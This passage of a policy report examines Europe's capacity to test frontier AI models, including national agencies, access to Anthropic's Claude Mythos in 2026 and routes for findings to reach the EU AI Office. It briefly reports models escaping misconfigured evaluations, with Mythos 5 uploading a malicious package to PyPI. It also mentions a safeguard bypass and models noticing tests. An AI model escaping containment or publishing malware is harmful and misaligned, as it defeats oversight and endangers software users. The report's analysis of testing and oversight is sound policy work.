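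In July 2025 AESIA still had no legally approved budget of its own, and the ministry paid its expenses under a transitional rule, according to BOE (2025). In August 2026 the Spanish cabinet raised the limits on what the agency may commit to spend in future years, which gives the clearest view of its priorities. The Ministerio de Hacienda lists planned agreements and services worth about €6.7 million from 2026 to 2028. These include €2.25 million for administrative support, €2 million for university chairs in AI, about €1.5 million for a regulatory sandbox and €300,000 for an agreement on tests in real-world conditions.

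Another €200,000 is for an agreement on *seguridad IA*, which can mean AI safety or AI security. The list excludes salaries, so it is not the agency's whole budget, but it shows how little outside expertise on this subject AESIA plans to buy. The UK's AI Security Institute spends €200,000 per employee about every eight months.

Spain is paying for a regulatory sandbox, which in the AI Act is a supervised programme where a company tries out a system, with advice from the authority, before selling it. Security testers use "sandbox" for something different, an isolated computer environment that a model should not be able to leave.

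AESIA's main strength is its head start in applying the Act, which is useful to Europe but does not provide testing capacity. Other countries are already drawing on this experience. In September 2026, AESIA received officials from Poland and Lithuania in A Coruña to advise them on the regulation, as part of an EU project on implementing the Act in Spain, Poland and Lithuania, according to Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026).

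### Italy's two agencies

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 divides the work under the AI Act between two existing agencies: AgID, which promotes digital technology in public administration, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency. AgID is the notifying authority, so it approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. ACN is the market surveillance authority and the contact point for the EU institutions, and it can carry out inspections and impose penalties. The central bank and the securities and insurance regulators continue to supervise their own sectors.

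AgID has to judge whether a certifier is competent and independent, and ACN inspects finished AI systems such as hiring software. Neither job involves measuring a frontier model's dangerous capabilities. The law sets up no separate team for frontier models, and public bodies generally have to carry out their new tasks with existing staff and budgets.

If Italy decided to test frontier models, ACN would be the obvious agency to start with. Like ANSSI in France and the BSI in Germany, it responds to cyberattacks and knows the networks it protects. But ACN combines cyber expertise and regulation in one agency, so developers would have even more reason to be cautious than they have with Germany's BNetzA. ACN would need a firm internal barrier to keep confidential findings from its inspectors.

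### Ten Dutch regulators and a report that keeps slipping

The Dutch plan spreads supervision much more widely. Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), an April letter to parliament, proposes ten market surveillance authorities so that companies can keep dealing with regulators they know. The labour inspectorate would supervise AI in lifts, the product safety authority AI in toys, and the health inspectorate AI in medical devices. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise most of the AI that judges use.

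Two bodies would coordinate supervision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the data protection authority, would oversee banned practices, transparency rules and most high-risk uses that have no regulator yet, such as those in education and employment. The Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the digital infrastructure inspectorate, would be the central contact point and share supervision of critical infrastructure with the transport inspectorate. The letter leaves supervision of general-purpose models to the European Commission.

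In April the Dutch government accepted that its national law would probably be late. Companies' duties apply anyway, because an EU regulation takes effect without a national law, but the authorities only receive their powers once parliament passes the bill. The government cannot submit the bill until it has found all the money for it.

Dutch public bodies do test AI. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the data protection authority (AP) tested several commercial chatbots as voting aids and warned that they steered people towards a few parties. The test covered leading models but examined only their advice to voters, and anyone with an ordinary account could have repeated it.

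The applied research organisation TNO has done more work on evaluation methods. TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) describes an evaluation toolkit it is building with other organisations, on the premise that a model with a low benchmark score may still suit a particular task. TNO also runs the AI Oversight Lab, which assesses models for bias, transparency and compliance on behalf of public bodies. Assessing a model for a particular task is sensible for a city that wants to buy an AI system. Security testers have to consider other tasks too, because an attacker may find a dangerous use for a model that is harmless in a city office.

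TNO has also developed a national language model, GPT-NL, with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research. The project had a public budget of €13.5 million. Five organisations began studying the model's beta version in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. People who have trained a model know a good deal that testers need, so the Netherlands would have some expertise to build on. But there is no public evidence that TNO, the AP or the RDI has tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

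In the summer, members of the Dutch parliament asked the government what it thought of having no independent capacity to test the models on which the Dutch economy depends. The state secretary for the digital economy, Aerdts (2026), did not dispute this description in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*. She replied at the end of August that several ministries were exploring an independent AI safety institute on the British model, and that she expected their advisory report in September.

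On 17 September the prime minister, Rob Jetten, went further and said he wanted such an institute, preferably set up with countries such as France, the UK and Germany (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*, 2026). In early November, the advisory report was expected in December (Gore-Langton, *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, 2026). In its new AI strategy, published that week, the government said only that it was still exploring whether to have an institute.

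The strategy includes no money for an institute either. Its only funding figure is €120 million for a European AI project to develop technology and infrastructure, according to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026). Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, had proposed the institute to Jetten. He called the strategy "a toothless tiger", a criticism of the whole plan that also applies to its handling of the institute. The strategy also names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as partners, all of which already have AI safety institutes.

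### Why a robot test is not a frontier test

Since 2023 the Commission and the member states have funded facilities for testing AI in four sectors: manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and smart cities. These testing and experimentation facilities have a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Companies bring products that are close to sale and try them under realistic conditions, with equipment that a small firm could not afford.

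To test an apple-picking robot, testers need an orchard, varied weather and some people walking about. They count how many apples the robot picks and how many it bruises, and check whether it stops when somebody steps in front of it. The manufacturer has described what the robot is for, so everyone knows what counts as success.

Testing a medical product requires patient data and reliable diagnoses to compare its results with. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. If it finds 90 of the tumours and raises 45 false alarms among the 900 healthy patients, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. A hospital that knows how common the disease is among its patients can use these figures to estimate how many tumours the program would miss in a year.

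Averages like these are much less useful for dangerous capabilities. A medical program that succeeded in only 10% of cases would be useless, but an attacker whose model completes a cyberattack in 10% of attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Testers therefore want to know the most a model can do with good tools, skilled instructions and many attempts, including things its developer never intended. Unlike an apple-picking robot, the model may also refuse to cooperate or notice that it is being tested.

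The two kinds of test also differ in who may see the results. The results of an orchard test can be published, but a list of the questions about biological weapons that a model answered correctly should be kept secret. The sector facilities have little reason to employ people with security clearance, so they cannot replace an institute.

These facilities could still help a security institute. For example, a manufacturing facility owns real industrial control equipment that the institute could use for experiments like INESIA's replica of a road tunnel.

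### Does every state need an institute?

Member states almost certainly should not each set up their own institute to test frontier models. If all 27 employed 20 frontier testers each, they would need 540 people, more than twice the UK institute's staff. The AI Office struggles to fill even single posts in this field. Most of these institutes would run the same tests on the same models, and developers would be unlikely to negotiate access with all 27.

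Smaller member states can use quite a lot of France's work without having to ask for it. PANAME is free, and recommendations based on INESIA's tunnel test apply to tunnels anywhere. However, France has no general duty to brief states such as Lithuania or Portugal on the most sensitive findings.

Germany's DE-AISI offers more in principle, because it is meant to work with similar bodies abroad, but it has offered less so far, and no test by the institute is publicly known yet. According to The Decoder, its goal is to assess what advanced models mean for cybersecurity *in Germany*. A state without any testers also has no similar body for DE-AISI to work with.

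The EU AI Office is the only one of the three whose job is to protect all member states equally. It has the legal powers and some experience from the International Network's joint tests. National regulators can call on the Scientific Panel's experts for help enforcing the Act, though they may have to pay for it.

Breached.Company (2026), a cybersecurity news site, describes a Commission plan for a dedicated EU capacity to evaluate advanced models before they reach the European market, and for a secure platform where hospitals, banks, energy companies and public administrations can try out AI in simulated environments. Small states would gain the most, since they are the least able to build these themselves. But both are still only planned, and the new evaluation capacity would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as existing testing bodies.

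None of the three can supply knowledge of a country's own weak points. Most Estonians use a national digital identity to deal with the state, and many use it to vote. Somebody in Estonia has to know that system well enough to recognise from other countries' test results when a new model threatens it.

That takes a handful of people, probably inside the national cybersecurity agency. They should have security clearance, so that larger states can share confidential information with them, and enough practical experience to rerun a published test on a copy of local equipment.

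The Netherlands is large enough to do more, and Jetten's idea of a joint institute is worth serious consideration. One institute owned by several countries would share the costs and give developers a single partner. It would also need rules on whose secrets the staff may see and which government decides whether to publish a result. The UK's position outside the EU is a further complication. It would be simpler for the countries to divide up the subjects. The Dutch could test whether models can interfere with locks, pumping stations and flood barriers, which they know especially well, and exchange the results for French or British work on other risks.

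## Access to Claude Mythos in 2026

In 2026 European governments learned how much their testing depends on a developer's consent. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute published test results six days later. The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the first EU agency known to have received the model, did not get it until September.

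During those months, people used the word "access" loosely. An agency in contact with a developer may only be exchanging emails. In a briefing, the developer's staff explain what the model can do, and the agency has to take much of it on trust. Access for cyber defence lets an agency run the model to find and repair software flaws, while access for evaluation lets it measure what the model could do for an attacker. Both kinds of access may involve the same model and even the same login, but a developer's terms can allow one and forbid the other.

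### The British head start

Anthropic's programme for early users, Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Haeck and Clark (2026), in *European regulators sidelined on Anthropic superhacking model*, report that the inner circle was 12 technology companies, all headquartered in the United States. Another 40 organisations received the model, but Anthropic did not name them.

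The UK's AI Security Institute had access to Mythos for evaluation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on 10 April that the institute had tested the model and had already "taken action on our findings". The institute probably had the model before the public announcement, since its long simulated attacks take time to run and check. It had suitable tests ready because it had been measuring models' hacking skills since 2023.

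The institute kept its access after the first report. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos in mid-May. The new version completed the simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed the industrial simulation, which no model had managed before, in three of ten. April's reassuring result on industrial equipment was therefore out of date within five weeks, which a tester without continued access could not have discovered.

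According to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, Anthropic also says the institute helped test the safeguards of Fable 5, a version of the model for general use, before its launch in June. France and Germany would like this kind of pre-deployment access for their own institutes. But Anthropic could decide separately on access to each new version, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* quotes an insider as saying that the British had not received Mythos 5.1.

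### What Germany, France and Brussels had in the spring

Haeck and Clark spoke to officials from eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI reported talks with Anthropic about Mythos. A BSI spokesperson said the talks began a few weeks before the announcement. BSI president Claudia Plattner said in *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026) that the agency had not been able to test the model but had learned about how it works in personal discussions with the developers.

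The BSI therefore had contact with Anthropic and a briefing. A few weeks' warning helps an agency that has to advise companies on which systems to repair first, but the briefing did not let the BSI check Anthropic's claims. A spokesperson for the Dutch cybersecurity agency also said that the impact of the flaws was hard to verify without technical details. In June, dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that the BSI was still in contact with Anthropic and that the German government had initially received no access. It is unclear from these statements whether the BSI received the model later.

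On 30 April, Vincent Strubel, director general of France's ANSSI, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence that the agency had no access to Mythos. He said ANSSI was judging it from indirect accounts, which called for some caution (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026).

Strubel told the inquiry that a model like Mythos could help a human attacker find and exploit flaws, but that running a whole attack was still a human task. The UK institute had reported 17 days earlier that Mythos could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. That network had no active defenders, so Strubel may have been right about well-protected targets, but his general statement was more reassuring than the published evidence justified. Lack of access does not fully explain this, because anyone could read the British report, but an agency whose staff had watched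 the model complete such an attack would probably have described it differently.

He was describing ANSSI's position on that day, and the agency may have gained access later. He did not say whether any other member of INESIA had the model, and it is unclear whether INESIA's December tests included it.

The AI Office did not have access to the model either. Its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. She said her office's analysis had found significant capabilities, though the analysis presumably relied on what others had published. Anthropic declined an invitation to meet the members of parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice.

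The office could do little more than ask for access. Laura Caroli, who advised on the drafting of the AI Act, told Haeck and Clark that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The office's powers to demand access also did not start until August. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in May that from August the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

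### An offer in June and a model in September

Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The visit may have helped, but Anthropic was already preparing to offer models of this class more widely, so it might have let ENISA join anyway.

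The two sides then had to agree on terms. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one question was how far Anthropic's own access to EU systems would extend when European bodies used Mythos. The worry was reasonable, because a model has to read code to find its flaws, and if the model runs on an American company's servers, the code has to be sent there. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the European side needed a framework guaranteeing secure access. Europe's own caution therefore probably caused some of the delay.

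The US government caused further delay. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive within days of Fable 5's release in June, after researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the directive required it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all non-US nationals, and because it could not reliably identify those users, it switched off both models for all customers. As Anthropic described it, the directive would have shut out British testers as well as those in the EU.

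The restrictions ended on 30 June, but accounts differ on who regained access to Mythos 5. Techzine mentions only approved US organisations, while the German Marshall Fund also lists participants in Project Glasswing. If the German Marshall Fund is right, ENISA could get access once it had agreed terms with Anthropic, but if only US organisations were eligible, it still had to wait for eligibility to change.

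Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after the first announcement and more than three months after Anthropic's offer.

### What is confirmed about ENISA's tests

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing both models, but Regnier's published words confirm this only for Mythos 5. He said that ENISA had also received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. Only access to Astra is confirmed, but ENISA was probably testing it too, since it would have had little other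 use for the model.

The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic declined to comment. ENISA (2026) published a paper on frontier AI and cybersecurity in July, two months before it received the model. The September reports contain no test results or description of the tasks.

Techzine reports that ENISA may use Mythos only for defence and did not receive version 5.1. The Next Web notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration ENISA was testing, so the strength of the model's safeguards is unknown.

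These terms gave ENISA access for cyber defence. ENISA could still learn something about the danger, because a model that finds many flaws in European software for a defender could also find them for an attacker. But a simulated attack like the British one measures whether a model can combine flaws to take over a network, and it is unclear whether ENISA's terms allow such a test.

Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and the AI Office is not publicly known to have used its power to demand access to Mythos. The Next Web treats the arrangement as an early example of the AI Act at work and cites Article 55, though that article sets out duties for providers.

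The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, also separates defence from evaluation. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, are to build an EU testing platform by the end of 2026. The platform is for cyber defence, not for checking compliance with the AI Act. The Commission plans a separate evaluation capacity for 2027 to assess systemic risks.

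Users of the platform will have to arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. The platform will therefore give agencies a safe place for testing, but they still won't be able to test Mythos there if its developer has refused them access.

It is important to keep this model in a secure environment. The day before Regnier's confirmation, Anthropic published an assessment of misconfigured evaluations in which four of its models had reached the open internet. The Next Web reports that one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download. The incident makes the long talks about secure access easier to justify.

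### What French and German officials concluded about dependence

Strubel had warned the French inquiry in April that a foreign government could use export controls as a "kill switch" to cut off digital services, and said such risks were not theoretical. He was speaking about technology in general, but the US directive in June used export controls to cut off the two Anthropic models. He also said that nobody had a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology.

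He distinguished the United States from China because the United States is formally an ally. But he argued that technology choices can bind a country for 20 or 30 years, and nobody can promise that today's alliances will last that long. He said France should therefore consider what a foreign state could do, whatever it currently intends. He thought European companies could soon match the best models at finding and repairing flaws, and considered Mythos one step in a predictable development.

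ENISA's paper partly supports him. The agency expects models that anyone can download to reach a similar level within 9 to 12 months. European testers could then study these capabilities without Anthropic's permission, but attackers could also use them without it. Early access would still give defenders those months to prepare. ENISA also wants European organisations to develop their own models, which is a slower and more expensive way to reduce dependence.

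German officials focused more on access and testing. Plattner said in April that it was a "pressing" question whether tools this powerful would be on the open market at all, and that the answer would affect national and European security and sovereignty. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted the new DE-AISI to test models such as Mythos quickly, but Anthropic can refuse the institute access as easily as it can refuse the BSI.

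By October, Plattner considered the AI industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Plattner heads the only national agency in the April survey that had been talking to Anthropic.

### Did separate requests weaken Europe?

Separate national requests could weaken Europe's bargaining position. If Anthropic had offered the BSI the model in April on loose terms and the BSI had accepted, the Commission would have found it harder to insist on stricter terms for ENISA, and other governments might have hurried to make their own deals. A developer could also use access to reward the governments that criticised it least.

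In May, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, offered the Commission access to a new model and said the company had also started contacting member states. Such parallel talks give a company the opportunity to play the Commission and member states off against one another, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI did so. Its stated aim was to help protect European institutions and infrastructure.

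There is little evidence that European bodies made competing requests for access to Mythos. Seven of the eight agencies in the April survey reported no talks with Anthropic, and the BSI is not known to have reached an agreement that undercut the Commission. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked for access for ENISA, the agency Anthropic later chose. If Europe made a mistake, it was more likely the failure to make a strong joint request early enough. Daniel Privitera of KIRA said in April that Europe had no plan for securing access, and the Commission's trip to San Francisco came seven weeks after the announcement.

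The comparison with OpenAI also counts against the view that competition between national agencies delayed access to Mythos. Europe was just as divided in September, yet ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release. The comparison is imperfect, because ENISA already had an arrangement with OpenAI, and the company had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival. But those differences, together with the US directive and the talks on security, explain the delay better than competition between agencies.

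### Did cyber expertise open doors?

A competing explanation is that agencies with known cyber expertise could make more progress with Anthropic than Brussels could. The BSI's early contact with the company supports this. Britain's national institute, which had years of testing experience, also received the model immediately, although Britain had longer relations with the developers too.

ANSSI has expertise comparable to the BSI's, yet it had no access at the end of April. The BSI's expertise is known to have led to conversations, while ENISA, an EU agency, obtained the model after the Commission negotiated for it. Expertise may have helped ENISA too, since Anthropic made its offer to the EU's cyber agency and not to the AI Office, which can fine the company. But Project Glasswing was a cyber defence programme, so ENISA was the natural choice anyway.

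Much of the information about access to Mythos is not public. Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by July, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. By September it had about 200, including NATO, Techzine reports. A national agency could have joined without announcing it. It is also unknown how many European governments asked for Mythos, and why Anthropic accepted or refused them.

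The Commission complained in its Action Plan that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often decide who can use such models. It wants to publish a European blueprint by the end of 2026 with criteria for granting access to EU bodies, national authorities and operators of critical infrastructure. The blueprint is also meant to help organisations with access to the same model share what they learn, and to plan for a developer or foreign government withdrawing it. National agencies could still request access themselves, but Anthropic would find it harder to offer them different terms unnoticed. However, the blueprint will not oblige developers to grant access, and no European document can stop the US government from issuing another directive like the one in June.

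## How national test results can reach the AI Office

The AI Act does not mention national AI safety institutes. If INESIA or DE-AISI found a dangerous capability in a frontier model, nothing in the Act would oblige it to tell the AI Office. The Act sets up several channels between the member states and Brussels, but they start with market surveillance authorities or independent experts, so an institute would usually need one of them to pass on its finding.

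### The AI Board and the market surveillance authorities

Every member state has a representative on the AI Board, and the AI Office acts as its secretariat, so a French or German official could bring a finding to a meeting. The Board met ten times between September 2024 and November 2026, according to the European Commission. *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (The Watcher Post, 2026) reports that in September 2026 members discussed the Commission's enforcement work and new cybersecurity plan. In November they compared experiences with AI literacy, regulatory sandboxes, market surveillance and banned practices, according to Uuk. No national institute is publicly known to have presented test results there.

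The Board is better suited to sharing testing methods than confidential information, because its observers include the EU's data protection supervisor and non-EU countries such as Norway and, since September, Moldova. The Board also cannot order a test, because its tasks are advice and coordination, as the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026).

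A market surveillance authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over a model provider. The request must be "necessary and proportionate" to help the authority with its own tasks under the Act, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. Article 75 covers a narrower case, in which an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, because it lacks information about the model the system is built on. Most rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so authorities have had little reason to use Article 75. No request under either article is publicly known.

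Neither INESIA nor DE-AISI is a market surveillance authority. The BNetzA is, so it could make a request based on a DE-AISI finding. It would still have to connect the request to its own supervision of AI products, which might be difficult if the finding were that a model is good at attacking power stations.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information,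 test the model or take other measures, and must inform the Board before it acts.

An institute cannot send an alert itself. The experts must be independent of AI providers, which does not obviously exclude an institute's employees, but they serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions. The institute would therefore have to convince one expert, who would have to convince 30 others. All the experts sign a declaration of confidentiality, but a developer that had agreed to show its model to a few testers in Berlin would probably still object to 60 people voting on an alert about it.

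An institute could also use the panel more discreetly, by giving it a general hint, such as that some models can now manipulate industrial equipment, and letting it seek the details from the providers. If a third of the panel's members agree, the expert in charge of a task can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and only that expert and two colleagues may see the answer. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

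The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, and no alert is publicly known. The panel is also supposed to help develop evaluation methods and benchmarks. An institute could contribute to that work immediately, without revealing anything about a particular model.

### Testing structures, secondments and informal contact

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure". According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 84 AI Act Union AI testing support structures*, these structures also give independent technical advice to the Board, the Commission and market surveillance authorities on request. A measurement laboratory such as France's LNE would be a plausible candidate, but no designation is publicly known. The structures may be of little use for frontier models, because the European Commission's *Recital 152* describes their purpose as supporting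 enforcement "as regards AI systems", and because a laboratory that answers requests for advice has no particular reason to volunteer its own findings.

Seconded staff could also bring knowledge to the AI Office. The Commission often borrows national officials, who remain employed by their home country. A tester from INESIA who spent two years at the AI Office would bring practical skills and contacts in Paris, but could not bring confidential results. Losing a good specialist would also strain a small institute. No such secondment from INESIA or DE-AISI is publicly known.

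The Commission could also appoint a national tester as an independent expert for a single evaluation. An institute that knows a model well through an access agreement with its developer could look less independent, because the Commission has to consider an expert's recent contracts with developers and the agreement might count as one.

Informal contact is the only one of these routes that a national institute is known to have used. In August, a spokesperson for the German digital ministry said DE-AISI was already exchanging information with the AI Office and with partner institutes in France and the UK, according to Pralle and colleagues. It is unclear whether these exchanges cover test results or mainly how to set up an institute. INESIA has not described how its work supports the AI Act at European level.

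National test results can also reach the AI Office through the developer. Signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to sending the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The European Commission notes in its Action Plan that they must include any available reports from external evaluations. If DE-AISI wrote a report after testing a model as an external evaluator, the developer would have to forward it. A developer that did not want to do so could ask DE-AISI for an oral briefing instead of a written report.

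### Following one finding to Brussels

Suppose a developer lends DE-AISI an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The testers find that the model can take over a type of control equipment common in European power stations. They repeat the attack to confirm the result, then tell the developer, which can add safeguards, retrain the model or delay the release. They also tell the German government, which can warn power companies about the weakness without mentioning the model.

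The institute could normally share its test method with the AI Office, because the method is its own work. It could probably also say that at least one recent model had passed the test. Its agreement with the developer would stop it from sharing the model's name, scores and records of what the model did, unless the two sides had agreed on an exception. The German government might also classify the details of the equipment, as EU law allows it to do for essential security interests. Both the developer and the government would then have to agree before the AI Office could see the full result.

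If the AI Office received everything, it could ask the provider for its own test results, demand access and rerun the attack. It would want to repeat the test regardless, because it would have to defend its conclusions against the provider's lawyers. If it received only the general finding, it could still build a similar test, but it would have to guess which models to try first.

A detailed report could also reach people the institute didn't intend to see it. Under the European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026, anyone who volunteers a document for fining proceedings agrees that the provider may get access to it. In practice, access is mostly limited to a small group of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider, who must keep the document confidential. The rules exempt correspondence with the member states' competent authorities, but the Commission may still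 disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. It is also unclear whether DE-AISI would count as such an authority, since it has no role under the Act. A sensible institute would therefore leave out any test questions it wanted to reuse.

Timing is a bigger problem. The AI Office may have no power over a model before its release, so it might be unable to act until the dangerous model is on the market. Until then, the outcome depends mostly on how the developer responds to DE-AISI's finding. If the developer fixes the model, Europe is safer even though the AI Office never learned about the finding. If it releases the model unchanged, the AI Office will be unaware of a danger that DE-AISI has found but cannot explain under its agreement.

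### Confidential access and enforcement

Developers may be less open even with a scientific institute if they expect its findings to reach a regulator. Pralle and colleagues describe how this could happen in Germany. A developer voluntarily shows DE-AISI a model, and the BNetzA learns about a problem through its role in the institute. The BNetzA then uses Article 88 to ask the Commission to act against the developer.

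The suggestion that DE-AISI give the BSI and the BNetzA only general findings does not cover the AI Office. But it would make little sense for DE-AISI to send the AI Office a developer's details while withholding them from the BNetzA because they might reach Brussels.

Receiving only general findings would create much more work for the AI Office, whose safety unit has only about 40 people. If five leading companies each had two relevant models, a general warning could lead to ten evaluations, while a finding that named the model would lead to one. A general warning might not keep the company anonymous anyway, for example if everyone in the field knew that only one company had lent DE-AISI a model that month.

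It is hard to know how much developers would hold back. Anthropic's choice of ENISA over the AI Office for Mythos fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because the programme was for cyber defence. Signatories to the Code of Practice have already agreed to send outside evaluators' reports to the AI Office, which suggests that the fear has limits. They may worry less about the office learning of a problem than about it hearing from somebody else before they have had time to examine the result or fix it.

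If so, a compromise could follow the practice of security researchers, who usually tell a software maker about a flaw and give it time to prepare a fix before they tell anyone else. An access agreement could give the developer 30 days to inform the AI Office of a serious finding. If the developer did not, or was about to release the model, the institute would tell the office only that a finding existed, and the office could use its own powers to obtain the details. Some developers would probably refuse such terms, so the institute would see fewer models. That seems acceptable, since an institute that could never warn the regulator about a dangerous model would be of limited use to the public.

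Neither country has published a rule on this. Wählisch thinks that what happens after a German tester discovers a serious risk matters far more than which city hosts the institute, although the choice of city has received much of the attention. The rule should be in place before the first agreement with a developer, because it would be much harder to add after a finding.

### What France and Germany did with security certificates

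France and Germany faced a related problem with security testing for products such as smart cards. A manufacturer selling a chip for bank cards or passports needed governments and customers in several countries to trust the chip. Without an agreement between countries to accept each other's test results, the manufacturer might have had to pay for similar tests in each one.

Under the SOG-IS agreement, named after a group of senior European officials for information security, national agencies accepted one another's certificates. The first version dates from 1999 and the current one from 2010. ANSSI and the BSI are members. The agencies use the Common Criteria, an international standard. The manufacturer states which attacks its product should resist, a laboratory examines the product and attacks it, and the national agency decides whether to issue a certificate. Seven levels, from EAL1 to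 EAL7, describe how thorough the examination was.

The members accepted one another's certificates for ordinary products up to EAL4. They accepted higher levels only for smart cards and similar devices, and for hardware with a protective "security box", and only from agencies that had qualified in those fields. According to ANSSI, France qualified in both, up to EAL7. The agencies also monitored one another's work and could restrict recognition where national security required it, according to BSI's *International recognition of IT security certificates*.

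The EU later built its own scheme, EUCC, on this agreement. ENISA set up a working group to prepare the successor to SOG-IS, and ENISA's *Ad-hoc Working Group 01* lists a review of SOG-IS's achievements among the group's main tasks. EUCC keeps the Common Criteria and the same basic method of testing. National agencies still have an important role, and ANSSI issued the first EUCC certificates, according to SecurityInformed. The main change is that an EU regulation now sets the rules and national schemes for the same products end.

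The change worried manufacturers. In comments on a draft, the industry association Eurosmart (2023) called it a critical issue that agencies would have no period in which they could issue both kinds of certificate. According to CyberCercle (2026), a French cybersecurity forum, the scheme now has a transition period, and manufacturers can convert some old certificates once an examiner has checked the new requirements.

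Some of the most useful cooperation between national agencies took place outside the rules. *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, by the certification company TrustCB, describes an informal arrangement in which the Dutch, French, German and Spanish agencies recognised one another's inspections of manufacturers' development and production sites for more than a decade. France and Germany have a separate agreement on a simpler, faster kind of certificate. The French and German agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, signed it in 2022, and their heads, Vincent Strubel and Claudia Plattner, renewed it in May 2024, according to ANSSI (2024).

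The precedent is encouraging because expertise could serve a European system while remaining in national bodies. The two agencies at its centre are also now part of INESIA and DE-AISI, so some of the necessary trust already exists. However, the first EU certificates came about 25 years after the first agreement.

### Why a model is harder to certify than a smart card

A smart card has a limited job, and its manufacturer specifies in advance what it should withstand, so two laboratories can try the same attacks on identical cards and expect similar results. A frontier model has no such specification, and its test results depend partly on the testers' skill and budget. If one laboratory finds a dangerous capability and another does not, the second may have tried less hard.

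Models also change much faster. An EUCC certificate is valid for five years, while a reassuring British result on Mythos and industrial equipment was out of date after five weeks. Software products have a milder form of this problem. A certificate traditionally applied to one frozen version, so a security update could leave the customer with an uncertified product. EUCC addresses this with certified patch management, in which examiners also assess how the manufacturer handles updates. Something similar could work for small changes to a model, but a new model with new capabilities needs new tests.

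Publishing the Common Criteria does little harm, because a manufacturer that prepares its smart card for the published attacks makes the card safer. An AI institute, however, has to keep part of its test secret from developers, which makes it harder for another institute to judge whether the test was good.

Developers also have less incentive to be tested than chip manufacturers, whose customers ask for certificates. A developer can sell a frontier model in Europe without any result from INESIA or DE-AISI, and a bad result would only cause it trouble.

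France and Germany could still limit the scope of mutual recognition, as SOG-IS did. They could start by recognising each other's cybersecurity tests, because the tasks often have a clear outcome and both agencies know the field. At first, recognition could mean that one institute accepts the other's result as a good reason to investigate. Tests of biological knowledge or political bias could wait until there is more agreement on how to do them.

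### Proposals for pooling

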